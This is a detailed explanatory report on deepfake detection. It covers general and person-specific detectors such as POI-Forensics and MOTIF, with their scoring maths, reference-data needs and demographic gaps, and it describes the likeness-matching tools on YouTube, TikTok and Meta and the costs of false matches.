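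These requirements come from what fact-checkers told WITNESS. One could not use a voice tool because it required programming in Python. Others had trouble interpreting confidence scores. Some abandoned a tool that had failed them once and never learned that its developers had improved it. Anlen and Wojciak accept a limit on transparency, because detailed information about training data can help attackers evade a detector. They recommend publishing the kinds of media a tool was trained to detect, but not its source code or the specific patterns it looks for.

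The scoring is less convincing. Developers assess their own tools on 59 items, for a maximum of 177 points. "Yes" earns three points, "to do" with a one-sentence justification earns two, and "no" with a justification earns one. A developer who had completed none of the items could still score 118 points, two thirds of the maximum, by answering "to do" to each one and giving a reason.

One item states that a tool's accuracy does not vary with the demographic group of the people shown. It is worth three points, the same as listing a support contact, so a tool with a wide gap between groups could lose only those three points for it. A tool that was equally inaccurate for every group could earn all three. Developers do not have to report a detection rate or false alarm rate for any group.

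TRIED is more useful as a list of questions for newsrooms to ask vendors than as a score. Accuracy needs a separate test. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) presents one that WITNESS built with Microsoft and Northwestern University, with more than 50,000 images, videos and sound recordings from a wide range of generators. In its *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (2025), WITNESS also urged NIST, the US standards agency, to build TRIED into its standards work.

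### Free, paid and restricted tools

*DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (2024) introduced a free, open platform with 17 detectors and compared it with other services. Deepware and WeVerify were also free and open, while Sensity, Pindrop Pulse and AI or Not were neither.

Free detection tools are not always reliable. In Mexico, an image appeared to show President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo. Journalists ran the original photograph and an altered version through several public detectors, which gave conflicting results, and one flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, who had better tools, found conclusive evidence of manipulation in the altered image.

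*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which professional investigators tested six public tools on genuine, edited and AI-generated images. Forensic tools caught most of the fakes but often flagged genuine images, while AI classifiers rarely flagged genuine images but missed many fakes. The two kinds of tool could therefore give conflicting results for the same image. The investigators did better than every tool, so a newsroom with a free detector and no trained investigator lacks the more reliable of the two.

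Some free tools are scams. In March 2026, AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam* described three websites that claimed to detect AI-written text. The sites flagged human writing in four languages, and even nonsense, as AI-generated, then offered to "humanize" it for a fee. In Hungary, pro-government influencers shared screenshots from one of the sites as supposed proof that AI had written the opposition's election programme.

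Better detection tools cost money, though paying for one doesn't guarantee reliable results. The African fact-checking organisation Dubawa told Agunwa and Cobbinah that some paid audio detectors are robust, but many newsrooms cannot afford them. A journalist quoted by Media.ba said much the same of AI tools in Bosnia, and that the most effective ones also take time to use. Anlen and Wojciak report that some services start out free or cheap and raise their prices once they have many users, which hurts newsrooms that depend on them.

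Even in rich countries, journalists can lack reliable detection tools. In January 2024, a recording made with a cloned voice appeared to capture a high school principal near Baltimore making racist remarks, and he received death threats. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), police used two forensics experts and FBI consultants to establish that the recording was fake. The magazine's review of the research suggested that no tool could have allowed a local reporter to determine this reliably.

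Shared detection services are a partial answer. India's Misinformation Combat Alliance runs a Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which added a commercial audio detector from the Swiss company Aurigin.ai, as Biometric Update reported in October 2025. The company advertises 97.7% accuracy, but that figure is little guide to how the detector performs on noisy clips in Indian languages. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force planned to extend its election support to Gabon in 2025 and Uganda in 2026, but WITNESS has said that expanding the Force's membership depends on money and staff. Journalists may also need this help when they are the targets. Reporters Without Borders counted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025 in *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (2026).

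### What a score tells a reporter

Someone who gets a result of "85% human" usually doesn't know what the detector was trained on, when its makers last updated it, or whether 85% means that 85 of 100 such clips are genuine. The share that are genuine also depends on which clips people choose to check.

Suppose a fact-checking group receives 30 suspicious clips, of which 20 are fake and 10 are genuine but disputed, as in the Ghanaian case. Its detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of genuine clips. It flags 16 fakes and two genuine clips, so 89% of its flags are correct, but four of the 12 clips it passes are fake. On a platform where 1% of uploads are fake, only about 4% of the same detector's flags would be correct, while more than 99% of the clips it passed would be genuine.

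A fact-checker can therefore trust a flag more than a platform can, and a clean result less. This makes a genuine recording hard to defend, because the only support a detector can provide is a clean result, and in this example one clean result in three is wrong.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists had deepfake detectors to help them verify videos. They sometimes relied on the detectors too heavily, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks were inconclusive. When the result contradicted their other checks, they often became less certain, and some began to doubt steps they had already completed.

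## Detectors built around one person

The Naples team tested the recordings of Palanivel Thiagarajan by comparing the voice with 50 minutes of his speeches, without needing to know which tool might have made a fake. Person-specific detectors work this way, and their capabilities depend heavily on how many genuine recordings of the person exist.

### From "is this fake?" to "is this that person?"

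Unlike a general detector, a person-specific detector needs no examples of fakes. Its designers assume that every forgery gets something about the person wrong, such as the shape of the face, the sound of the voice or the way the head moves during speech. Cozzolino and colleagues point out that this approach also covers "cheapfakes", crude forgeries made with ordinary editing software.

These detectors check whether the right person is speaking, so they will pass a genuine clip that someone has cut to reverse its meaning. An operator also has to know who a clip is supposed to show, for example from a caption.

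In *Identity-Driven DeepFake Detection*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary face recognition on face swaps of 4,000 people, with a genuine photograph of the claimed person as reference, and got an AUC of only 83.4%. Face recognition relies mostly on the inner face, around the eyes, nose and mouth, which a face swap fills with the victim's own features. Their alternative blanks out much of the inner face and compares what remains, since the swapping tools of the time left the rest of the head alone. It scored above 96% on three older datasets.

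Forgers have since moved on to tools that generate the whole head. *Protecting Celebrities from DeepFake with Identity Consistency Transformer* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes the same group's next system, which checks whether the inner and outer face belong to the same person. When other researchers later tested it on fully generated faces from seven tools, its AUC ranged from 50% to 75%.

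### From hours of footage to a few minutes

Researchers first built these detectors for world leaders. After a 2022 deepfake showed Ukraine's president admitting defeat, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) described a model of his facial and gestural habits built from more than eight hours of authentic video. The model can distinguish him from an impostor but cannot protect anyone else. Divya Perumal's 117 clinic videos would have to average more than four minutes each to provide as much footage.

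*ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) had already avoided this by training on people other than the person being protected. Its network is trained once, using only real videos of thousands of people, and learns to give similar outputs for clips of the same person and dissimilar outputs for clips of different people. To protect someone new, an operator supplies a few genuine videos of that person at test time.

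ID-Reveal reduces each video frame to 62 numbers that describe a 3D model of the face: 40 for its shape, 10 for its expression and 12 for the position of the head. A network analyzes how these numbers change over time. During training, a second network is trained to fool it by combining one person's face with another's expressions, which pushes the first network to learn movement as well as appearance. At test time, the system measures the distance between the suspect clip and the closest genuine video, and compares it with one fixed threshold for everybody. Genuine clips of people whose appearance and manner vary a lot between recordings will exceed that threshold more often and be wrongly flagged as fake.

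### How POI-Forensics scores a clip

POI-Forensics, which Cozzolino and colleagues published in 2022, uses a separate scale for each person. (POI stands for "person of interest".) It first cuts the suspect clip into three-second segments. For each segment, one network takes 25 images of the face and another takes a spectrogram of the sound, and each outputs a vector of 256 numbers. Both networks were trained on real videos of more than 5,000 people from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of interview footage.

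The similarity of two segments is the squared distance between their vectors with a minus sign, divided by a constant. Identical segments score zero, and less similar ones score further below it. The system compares each suspect segment with every genuine segment of the person and keeps the best match:

*S* = largest similarity between the suspect segment and any reference segment

It then converts *S* to a standard score:

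*z* = (*S* − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of *S* for the person's own genuine segments. To estimate them, the system scores each reference segment only against the person's other videos, since two moments from one recording would look too alike.

Suppose one woman's genuine segments average −40 with a standard deviation of 8. A segment at −56 then has a *z* of −2, which is suspicious. For a man whose genuine segments average −50 with a standard deviation of 12, a segment at −56 has a *z* of −0.5, which is unremarkable.

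If the scores of each person's genuine segments follow a standard bell curve, 10% of them fall below −1.28. An operator who flags everything below that value should get a 10% false alarm rate for everyone, without knowing anyone's gender or ancestry and without needing any examples of fakes.

The system computes *z* three times, for the picture, the sound and the two together, and keeps the lowest. A cloned voice over a genuine picture can therefore still be flagged. The system then averages the results over all the segments in the clip. After these last two steps, the 10% guarantee no longer strictly holds. If the three scores were independent, 27% of genuine segments would have at least one below −1.28, but averaging over segments makes extreme results rarer. An operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on genuine clips.

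Cozzolino and colleagues tested the system on more than 140 people from two datasets. FakeAVCeleb contains fakes of 500 celebrities, and KoDF contains Korean speakers.

| What the forger changed | AUC | Fakes caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only, with the person's genuine voice | 71.4% | 37.3% |
| Picture only, with somebody else's voice | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Voice only | 90.9% | 76.6% |
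| Picture and voice | 97.5% | 95.6% |

The system relies mostly on sound, catching on average 34% of the fakes from the picture alone, 74% from the sound alone and 76% with everything combined. The advertisement that copied Perumal belongs in the last row, where the results are best. But the cloned voices in FakeAVCeleb come from a 2018 tool, and current clones are probably much closer to the real voice.

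### What goes wrong with few recordings

The method requires ten 30-second videos. With fewer, the estimates of μ and σ become unreliable, and so does the threshold, which depends on them.

Suppose a person has only enough footage for five independent scores. The standard error of μ is then

σ ÷ √5 ≈ 0.45σ

The operator wants the cut-off to lie 1.28σ below the person's true average. If the estimate of μ is one standard error too high, the cut-off lies 0.83σ below the true average, and about 20% of genuine segments fall under the cut-off. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the cut-off lies 1.73σ below, and about 4% do. The error would be larger than this for roughly one person in three, and nobody could tell from the scores whether the estimate was too high or too low.

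The low false alarm rate is also a problem, because the lower cut-off misses more fakes. If fakes of this person score 3σ below the average, with the same spread, the intended cut-off misses 4% of them and the lower one misses 10%.

The detector also has to estimate σ from the five scores. With both sources of error, the false alarm rate averaged over many such people would be about 15% instead of 10%. People with little footage would therefore face more false accusations on average, even if the networks handled every face and voice equally well.

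The recommended ten videos reduce the problem but don't remove it. The ten segments of one video share a room, a camera and a mood, so 100 segments may give little more information than ten independent scores. With ten independent scores, an estimate of μ that is off by one standard error moves the false alarm rate to 5.5% or 17%, depending on the direction of the error.

Because *S* depends on the single closest match, one fake that slips into a small reference set could also make later fakes from the same tool pass as genuine. A president's staff can check where each clip came from, but a volunteer collecting clips of a local councillor from social media may not be able to.

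### How accuracy grows with the reference set

POI-Forensics benefits more from varied reference footage than from longer footage. With a single reference video, its AUC stayed at or below 84% however long the video was. With several videos it passed 90%, and it reached 92% with at least 40 segments, or two minutes of footage. This fits the scoring method, since a genuine clip needs only one close match, and recordings from different days, rooms and cameras make a match more likely.

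The length of the suspect clip also matters. For face swaps, three seconds were enough for perfect detection. For face reenactment, which keeps the victim's own face and changes its expressions or lip movements, the AUC rose from 70% and levelled off at about 80% after 20 seconds.

*CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reference data with a newer detector that uses only the picture. The detector fits a three-dimensional model to the face and unwraps it into a flat map, so that the left eye, for example, is always in the same place. A network trained on VoxCeleb2 then compares the maps from the suspect clip with those from the reference videos.

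Using ten reference videos instead of one raised CUPID's AUC on FakeAVCeleb by 11 points, and by more than 13 when the clips were heavily compressed. On DeepSpeak, the gains were 7 points and, with heavy compression, almost 5. The gains on KoDF were smaller. Using more frames from each video hardly helped and sometimes hurt. So a person with ten short clips from different occasions is better protected than one with an hour-long lecture.

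Affatato and colleagues also compared a separate threshold for each person with one shared by everybody in a dataset. The shared threshold lowered CUPID's balanced accuracy on good-quality video from 88.3% to 83.0%, and that of POI-Forensics, which they ran without sound, from 82.7% to 75.7%. The best personal thresholds for CUPID were close together, but a few for POI-Forensics were extreme, as high as 13.4. A properly standardised score should rarely go beyond 3, so the estimates of μ or σ for those people were probably far off.

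The personal thresholds in this comparison are optimistic, because the researchers chose them with access to fakes of each person. Outside a benchmark, an operator has at best the person's genuine clips. For the shared thresholds, the researchers also reported results at whichever value worked best on each dataset.

### Compressed video

Person-specific detectors have their clearest advantage on compressed videos, and videos on social networks have usually been compressed, sometimes several times. In *MOTIF* (October 2026), Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues tested their newest system and six others on four datasets, then tested them again after severely compressing the videos to imitate re-encoding by a platform. The table gives the average AUC.

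| Detector | Uses genuine clips of the person | Good quality | Heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | No | 95.2% | 70.4% |
| RealForensics | No | 91.4% | 69.6% |
| FTCN | No | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Seferbekov | No | 85.0% | 61.7% |
| MOTIF | Yes | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| ID-Reveal | Yes | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| POI-Forensics, picture only | Yes | 75.7% | 74.6% |

On good video, MOTIF trails the best general detector by 4.4 points. After compression it leads every other detector by at least 9.2. The four general detectors lost 24.6 points on average and MOTIF lost 4.6. General detectors look for fine traces of synthesis, which compression largely destroys, while the shape of a face survives. (Another comparison in the same paper gives the finished MOTIF an average of 93.1%, so its deficit on good video may be smaller.)

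MOTIF does much worse on some lip-sync fakes than its averages suggest. These fakes use genuine footage and change only the mouth to fit new words. On the lip-sync fakes in FakeAVCeleb, MOTIF had an AUC of 63.7% even at good quality, while LipForensics, which analyzes mouth movements, had 95.7%. On KoDF, MOTIF scored 97.2% on fakes from the same lip-sync tool. One difference is that FakeAVCeleb's videos are only 224 pixels wide and KoDF's are 1,920, so the mouth is much clearer in KoDF.

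MOTIF describes each frame with 150 numbers for the shape, expression and position of the head. When Affatato and colleagues retrained it on the shape numbers alone, the average AUC barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.4%. The detector mostly recognises the build of a face, which helps explain its weakness against lip-sync fakes, where the face really is the victim's. A scammer with Perumal's videos could easily make a lip-sync fake, and a detector that ignores sound would then have little evidence of the fake. Affatato and colleagues partly made up for this weakness by adding a second network that follows the movement of the lips.

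Compression also lowers MOTIF's performance more on recent fakes. Its AUC fell from 89.4% to 78.0% on DeepSpeak, which includes fakes made with newer tools. Noise is harder to handle than compression. When Cozzolino and colleagues added strong noise to both the picture and the sound of KoDF clips, POI-Forensics caught 53% of fakes at a 10% false alarm rate, down from 74%.

### One second, a few dozen photographs, one registered image

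Several newer systems seem to need far less data. If they worked as well as their headline figures suggest, most people with a phone could have a person-specific detector.

Boo, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Referee*, trained a network to compare a suspect video with one short genuine clip. Its AUC was 99.71% with either three seconds or one second of reference footage. But the training and test videos both came from FakeAVCeleb, and the network also learned from fakes, so it could use traces left by that dataset's forgery tools. When they removed the part of the network that carries the reference person's identity, the AUC fell only to 99.33%. The reference clip therefore contributed very little to this result, and shortening it could hardly lower the AUC.

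Other datasets are a better test. On FaceForensics++, Referee scored 79.8%, slightly below ID-Reveal's 81.3%. Even Referee's 79.8% may be too high, because FaceForensics++ has only one genuine video for most people, so the reference and the genuine test clip probably came from the same recording. On KoDF, Referee scored 99.4% without training in Korean. That test used only 100 genuine videos and 100 fakes, all with audio-driven faces. ICSAV, a detector that uses no reference, scored 99.2% on the same kind of test. Referee also looks for mismatches between lips and sound, which could account for most of its success there.

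In *Guard Me If You Know Me*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025) detect forged photographs with VIPGuard, a system built on a model that processes both images and text. They train the model to describe facial features and then to compare pairs of faces. Finally, they fit a small set of numbers to each protected person, using 20 to 30 genuine photographs of that person. Across 14 forgery tools, the AUC ranged from 89.0%, for images from OpenAI's GPT-4o, to 99.8%.

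The test covered only 22 people, with 20 genuine test photographs each. Two of the 14 tools had also produced fakes used in training, but results on the other 12 were mostly just as good. A harder trial used older datasets and a single photograph per person, without the final fitting step. The AUC in that trial was 88.0% on Celeb-DF and between 71.0% and 89.7% on fakes from seven other tools. The datasets changed along with the number of photographs, so the drop doesn't show how much each missing photograph reduces performance.

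Banks hold one picture of every customer who has registered with an identity document. In *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) use that picture to check the live video in which a customer proves who they are. A face-recognition network turns the registered picture and each video frame into vectors. The detector then tracks how far each frame is from the registered picture and from the next frame, because the identity in a deepfake tends to vary between frames.

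The system had an AUC of 95.7% on KoDF, where it was tested on 40 people who were not in the training data. On three other datasets, the AUC was between 75.9% and 85.3%. Using random frames instead of consecutive ones raised two of the three above 90% but slightly lowered the other. On KoDF, the changes between frames gave 94.2% on their own, so the registered picture added only about one point. Replacing the face-recognition network with one trained on more photographs with a newer method made far more difference, raising the AUC from 81.4% to 95.4% on KoDF and from 50.8% to 75.9% on Celeb-DF. For someone with a single picture on file, protection therefore depends mostly on how well a network trained on other people's faces represents theirs.

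This system does remain resistant to poor image quality. Under the strongest blur, its AUC on Celeb-DF fell by 4.3 points, compared with 34 for LipForensics and 29 for another general detector. Its AUC started lower than theirs, at about 76%, but ended well above both.

| System | Reference data | AUC on the main dataset | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee | One clip of 1 to 3 seconds | 99.7% | 79.8% and 99.4% |
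| VIPGuard | 20 to 30 photographs | 89.0% to 99.8% | Not tested |
| VIPGuard, without the final step | One photograph | Not tested | 71.0% to 89.7% |
| Bank check | One registered picture | 95.7% | 75.9% to 85.3% |

Amada and colleagues ran a better test of what reference pictures add, using the system that compares the inner and outer face with and without them. References raised its AUC from 80.6% to 96.1% on Celeb-DF and from 86.8% to 97.2% on Google's deepfake dataset. They did not help on a preview of Facebook's detection challenge, which contains deliberately degraded videos. The AUC there was 62.0% with references and 62.9% without. When Dong and colleagues introduced the system, they used ten pictures per person, taken from the test datasets' own genuine videos. Part of such gains may therefore come from pictures that share a recording with the test clip.

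Attackers don't face the same shortage of reference data. Amada and colleagues assume an attacker who has only the photograph on a stolen identity document and turns it into a live deepfake.

### Do these detectors serve every group equally?

The evaluations of POI-Forensics, CUPID, MOTIF, Referee, VIPGuard and the bank check report results by dataset, forgery method or picture quality. None of them gives error rates by sex, age or skin tone.

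The nearest thing to a demographic result is CUPID's performance on KoDF. Its AUC there was 78.9% at good quality, lower than on the other three datasets, and KoDF was the only dataset on which POI-Forensics beat it. Affatato and colleagues suspect that VoxCeleb2, CUPID's training data, contains too few Korean faces. But MOTIF, which they also trained on VoxCeleb2, scored 94.8% on KoDF, higher than on FakeAVCeleb or DeepSpeak. A shortage of Korean faces therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may matter more for CUPID, which relies on the look of the skin, than for MOTIF, which relies on geometry.

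Comparisons between datasets are a poor substitute for comparisons between groups in any case, because the choice of fakes changes the result so much. These are three published AUCs for the same two detectors on KoDF:

| Study | POI-Forensics | ID-Reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cozzolino and colleagues | 89.9% | 87.6% |
| Affatato and colleagues (MOTIF) | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| Boo and colleagues | 70.5% | 62.4% |

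The results for POI-Forensics differ partly because the MOTIF study ran it without sound. Boo and colleagues used only audio-driven fakes, which are among the hardest for detectors that check whether the face belongs to the right person. A reader who saw only their figures might conclude that these detectors fail Korean speakers, but the type of fake could explain the result.

A personal scale can equalise false alarm rates, but it can't equalise detection rates, so gaps are still likely. If a network was trained on few people who look or sound like someone, it may place that person and an impostor close together. Take two people with perfectly estimated thresholds and a false alarm rate of 10% each. If fakes of the first score 3σ below genuine clips on average and fakes of the second score only 1.5σ below, the detector catches 96% of the first person's fakes and 59% of the second's.

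The training data gives some hints about who POI-Forensics might protect less well. About 61% of the people in VoxCeleb2, its training set, are men, although Cozzolino and colleagues describe the range of ages and ethnicities as wide. The detector did worse on faces in profile, probably because most training videos show people from the front. It also identifies people less accurately when there are more candidates. Given a three-second segment, it named the right person 91% of the time with ten candidates and 73% with 200. Its developers did not report whether mistakes were more common among women, older people or any ethnic group. They could check this without recording new videos, because FakeAVCeleb and KoDF each contain more than 400 people and identify who appears in each video. They would only need to add group labels and use the same number of reference clips for each person.

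## Matching enrolled faces and voices on platforms

A person-specific detector can test a clip only after somebody has found it. Likeness matching finds such clips, but only for people who have enrolled. YouTube's version is open to the most people, and its terms are public in some detail.

### From enrolment to removal on YouTube

To enrol, a creator opens YouTube Studio, the site where people manage their channels, and agrees to let YouTube search for their face with biometric technology, which identifies people by physical measurements. They then submit an ID and a selfie video, and YouTube takes up to five days to verify their identity. Without this check, a stalker could enrol someone else's face and use the tool to see where it appears.

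Software turns the selfie video into a template that probably resembles ArcFace embeddings. YouTube also uses images of the person's face from their uploads. In experiments with POI-Forensics and CUPID, varied reference footage helped, so a creator with hundreds of videos may well get better matching than a new creator with only the selfie.

The software scans each new upload once for enrolled faces. It does not scan older videos (Rijo 2026, *Likeness detection*), so it will not find a fake uploaded before the victim enrolled. The enrolled person, or someone else with the right role on the channel, sees a list of possible matches and decides what to do about each one. They can request removal on privacy grounds, request removal for copyright infringement if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online.

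The list of matches can include genuine footage, such as a clip of the creator's own video on another channel. The privacy rules do not allow removal of such clips. YouTube says an empty list is normal, but an enrolled person can't tell from it whether nobody has faked them or the software has missed the fakes.

A privacy request goes to YouTube staff, who may see a still from the selfie video to help them recognise the person. Under YouTube's privacy guidelines, they consider whether the content is synthetic and realistic, whether the uploader labelled it, whether it uniquely identifies the person, and whether it is parody or satire or has other public-interest value. They also consider whether a well-known person appears to endorse a product or commit a crime. Most of these criteria should favour removing a fake advertisement that uses a doctor's face. But PPC Land documented scams in January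 2026 that used a financial creator's likeness and stayed up while YouTube was slow to respond.

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four grounds on which the uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; nobody altered it or made it with AI; or the person does not appear in it, which covers false matches. A claim does not count as a strike against the channel. YouTube's announcement gave no deadline for reviewing disputes and no figure for how many succeed.

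The third ground could lead to disputes. If Matthew Opoku Prempeh had enrolled before the 2024 campaign and filed a claim against the genuine video of his promise to Ghana's miners, the uploader would have had to argue that the recording was real. A reviewer would then have had to decide whether it was, which Ghanaian newsrooms could not do without outside experts.

Few matches lead to removal requests. Amjad Hanif, who runs creator products at YouTube, told CNBC that creators usually look at a match and decide that they don't mind it. Agents and rights advocates blamed confusion and lack of awareness, according to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025). Both explanations could be right, since a list that mixes fakes with harmless clips would produce few requests even from people who understood it. Hanif gave no accuracy figures, so it's unclear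 from the low number of requests whether the matching works.

### Who could join, and when

YouTube opened the tool in stages, beginning with people who were already famous.

| Date | Who could join, or what changed |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | YouTube announces a partnership with the talent agency CAA, with tests on actors and athletes to follow |
| April 2025 | YouTube names its first creator testers, including MrBeast and Doctor Mike |
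| October 2025 | Members of the Partner Program, YouTube's revenue-sharing scheme, start to get access |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Entertainers represented by talent agencies and management companies |
| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 or over, in countries where the tool is available |
| September 2026 | YouTube announces matching of speaking voices, due later in the year |
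| December 2026 | YouTube starts to offer matching of singing voices to artists |

The order makes sense if the aim is to protect the people forgers copy most. Mikhail Varshavski, the physician known as Doctor Mike, has more than 14 million subscribers and reviews dozens of AI-manipulated videos of himself every week. The first one he saw, on TikTok, used his likeness to sell a "miracle" supplement. Divya Perumal had a similar problem with a tiny fraction of his audience, and under YouTube's order she would have waited about a year longer than he did.

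"All creators" in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) meant members of the YouTube Partner Program, of whom there were more than three million. Smaller channels had to wait until May 2026 for access. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* noted that YouTube declined to name the participants in that pilot, so outsiders could not check which countries or parties it included.

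YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) made entertainers eligible to use its likeness detection tool without a YouTube channel. Other people set the tool up as the owner or manager of a channel. Anyone with a Google account can open a channel, and a YouTube spokesman has said that anybody can use the tool, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. But a patient who has never posted a video has little reason to look for protection in software for managing videos.

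### Who is still outside

Children cannot enrol. The scan still processes their faces when they appear in other people's videos, because the software has to examine a face before it can discard it. A parent or guardian can file a privacy complaint for a child, but has to find the video first.

The tool is also unavailable in some countries, and where it is available, adults need an accepted ID and a camera. Verification can fail when the name on the ID doesn't match the name on the Google payment profile, which YouTube describes as a problem for teams that share one account. This could presumably also affect people who have recently changed their name, for example after marrying.

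Many more adults have probably never heard of the tool. Those who have may reasonably think it is for performers, since YouTube's announcements mostly featured stars, politicians and creators. Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* quotes YouTube spokesman Jack Malon as saying that new and established creators would have access to "the same level of protection". Access is more equal than it was, but protection depends on who signs up and how much help they have afterwards. A star can have an editor go through the matches. YouTube does not accept privacy complaints from a victim's co-workers, so Perumal's receptionist could file one for her only after getting a suitable role on the clinic's channel.

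Enrolment on YouTube also protects people only on YouTube. Perumal's deepfake was an advertisement on Facebook, so enrolling on YouTube would not have helped detect it.

### TikTok and Meta

TikTok launched its own tool globally on 20 November 2026. The tool lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image, and TikTok is introducing it gradually, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). A company official linked the launch to the 2027 elections in Italy, France and Greece. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) reports that users prove their identity through an outside service and then receive notifications of matches.

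TikTok's rules protect more people than its detection tool does. TikTok bans AI-generated likenesses of anyone under 18, and of private adults who have not given permission, according to *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*. A private person therefore has a stronger claim to removal than a politician, whom people may imitate for satire, but only the politician gets software that finds the fake. The ban has little effect for the private person until someone notices the video and reports it.

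In October 2024, Meta announced a face-matching system to catch "celeb-bait", fraudulent advertisements that use a famous face. If Meta's other systems suspect that an advertisement is a scam using a public figure's image, the software compares the face with that person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the face matches and Meta decides that the advertisement is a scam, Meta blocks it. The company planned to enrol about 50,000 public figures in the first large trial, notify them and let them opt out. In the European Union and Britain, where Meta added the system in 2025, public figures had to opt in.

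| | YouTube | TikTok | Meta, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Adult creators in supported countries; entertainers without a channel | Politicians and accounts with many followers | Public figures whom Meta selects |
| Reference data | Selfie video and the person's own uploads | Face data from the identity check | Profile pictures |
| What the software searches | New uploads | New uploads | Advertisements that Meta already suspects |
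| Who acts first on a match | The enrolled person | The enrolled person | Meta |

Meta's design requires much less effort from the person it protects, who doesn't have to hear of the tool, find an ID or work through a list of matches. Its weakness is that the software only compares faces in advertisements that the scam filter flags. If the filter catches 60% of fraudulent advertisements and the matcher recognises 95% of the faces in them, the system stops 57% overall.

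An Auckland eye surgeon like Perumal is unlikely to be among 50,000 public figures chosen worldwide. But the advertisement that used her face also copied Mike McRoberts, a well-known New Zealand journalist. If Meta had enrolled him, a match on his face could have stopped the advertisement. Less famous people therefore get some protection when a scammer puts them beside a celebrity, but a scammer who knows how the system works can leave the celebrity out.

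### False matches and missed matches

A matcher can mistake a stranger for the enrolled person (a false match) or fail to recognise the enrolled person's face (a missed match). As with the detectors in earlier sections, changing the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, but here the number of comparisons is very large.

Suppose the software makes one false match in every million comparisons and scans a million faces a day. A million is a modest guess, since users upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute. At 200 hours a minute, four different faces per hour of video would already come to more than a million a day. Then

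false alerts a day for one enrolled person = faces scanned × false match rate = 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

Someone who gets one false alert a day, and takes 30 seconds to dismiss it, spends about three hours a year dismissing alerts about strangers. Someone whose group has ten times the false match rate gets ten a day and spends about 30 hours a year. If three million people enrol and each gets one false alert a day, the platform sends out three million a day.

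A tenfold difference in false matches can come from a small difference in how well the software tells faces apart. Suppose the similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve. A threshold that lets through one stranger in a million is then 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If strangers in another group score half a standard deviation higher on average, about one in 100,000 of them will pass the same threshold.

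The operator could raise the second group's threshold by half a standard deviation, which would bring its false matches back down to one in a million. Suppose, though, that fakes of an enrolled person score 6.4 on average in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The original threshold would miss one fake in 20, and the higher one would miss one in eight. The second group will therefore have either more false alerts or more missed fakes than the first, unless the operator uses a better network.

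The most detailed public measurements of such differences come from NIST. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people, taken from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. They were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. They were also higher for women than for men, though this difference was smaller, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

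Missed matches varied much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three, and the pattern depended more on the algorithm. In the lower-quality photographs taken at border crossings, missed matches were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.

These figures measure algorithms from 2019, not the systems that YouTube, TikTok and Meta use, and face recognition has improved a great deal since then. NIST's photographs show real people who were mostly facing the camera, while a platform has to match moving, compressed and sometimes synthetic faces. The ratios between groups are probably a better guide than the error rates, though they may have shrunk too.

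Some evidence suggests that developers can avoid the gaps. In the NIST tests, several algorithms developed in China did not have the usual excess of false matches for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. A few of the most accurate algorithms for searching a large gallery of faces had no detectable gap in false matches. What platforms do is closer to searching a gallery, so a company that picked its algorithm carefully might have only small gaps, but outsiders can't tell without measurements from the company.

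The tenfold example also ignores who else is on the platform. NIST found that false matches occur mainly between people of the same sex, similar age and similar origin. An enrolled Ghanaian woman will seldom match a Polish man, even if the software is inaccurate on Ghanaian faces. The number of false alerts she gets therefore depends on how many of the scanned faces belong to women of similar age and origin.

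Suppose face-matching software scans a million faces a day. Its false match rate is one in a million within group A and one in 100,000 within group B, and it never matches a face from one group to a face from the other.

| Make-up of the uploads | Daily false alerts for a person in A | Daily false alerts for a person in B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 0.1 | 9.0 |

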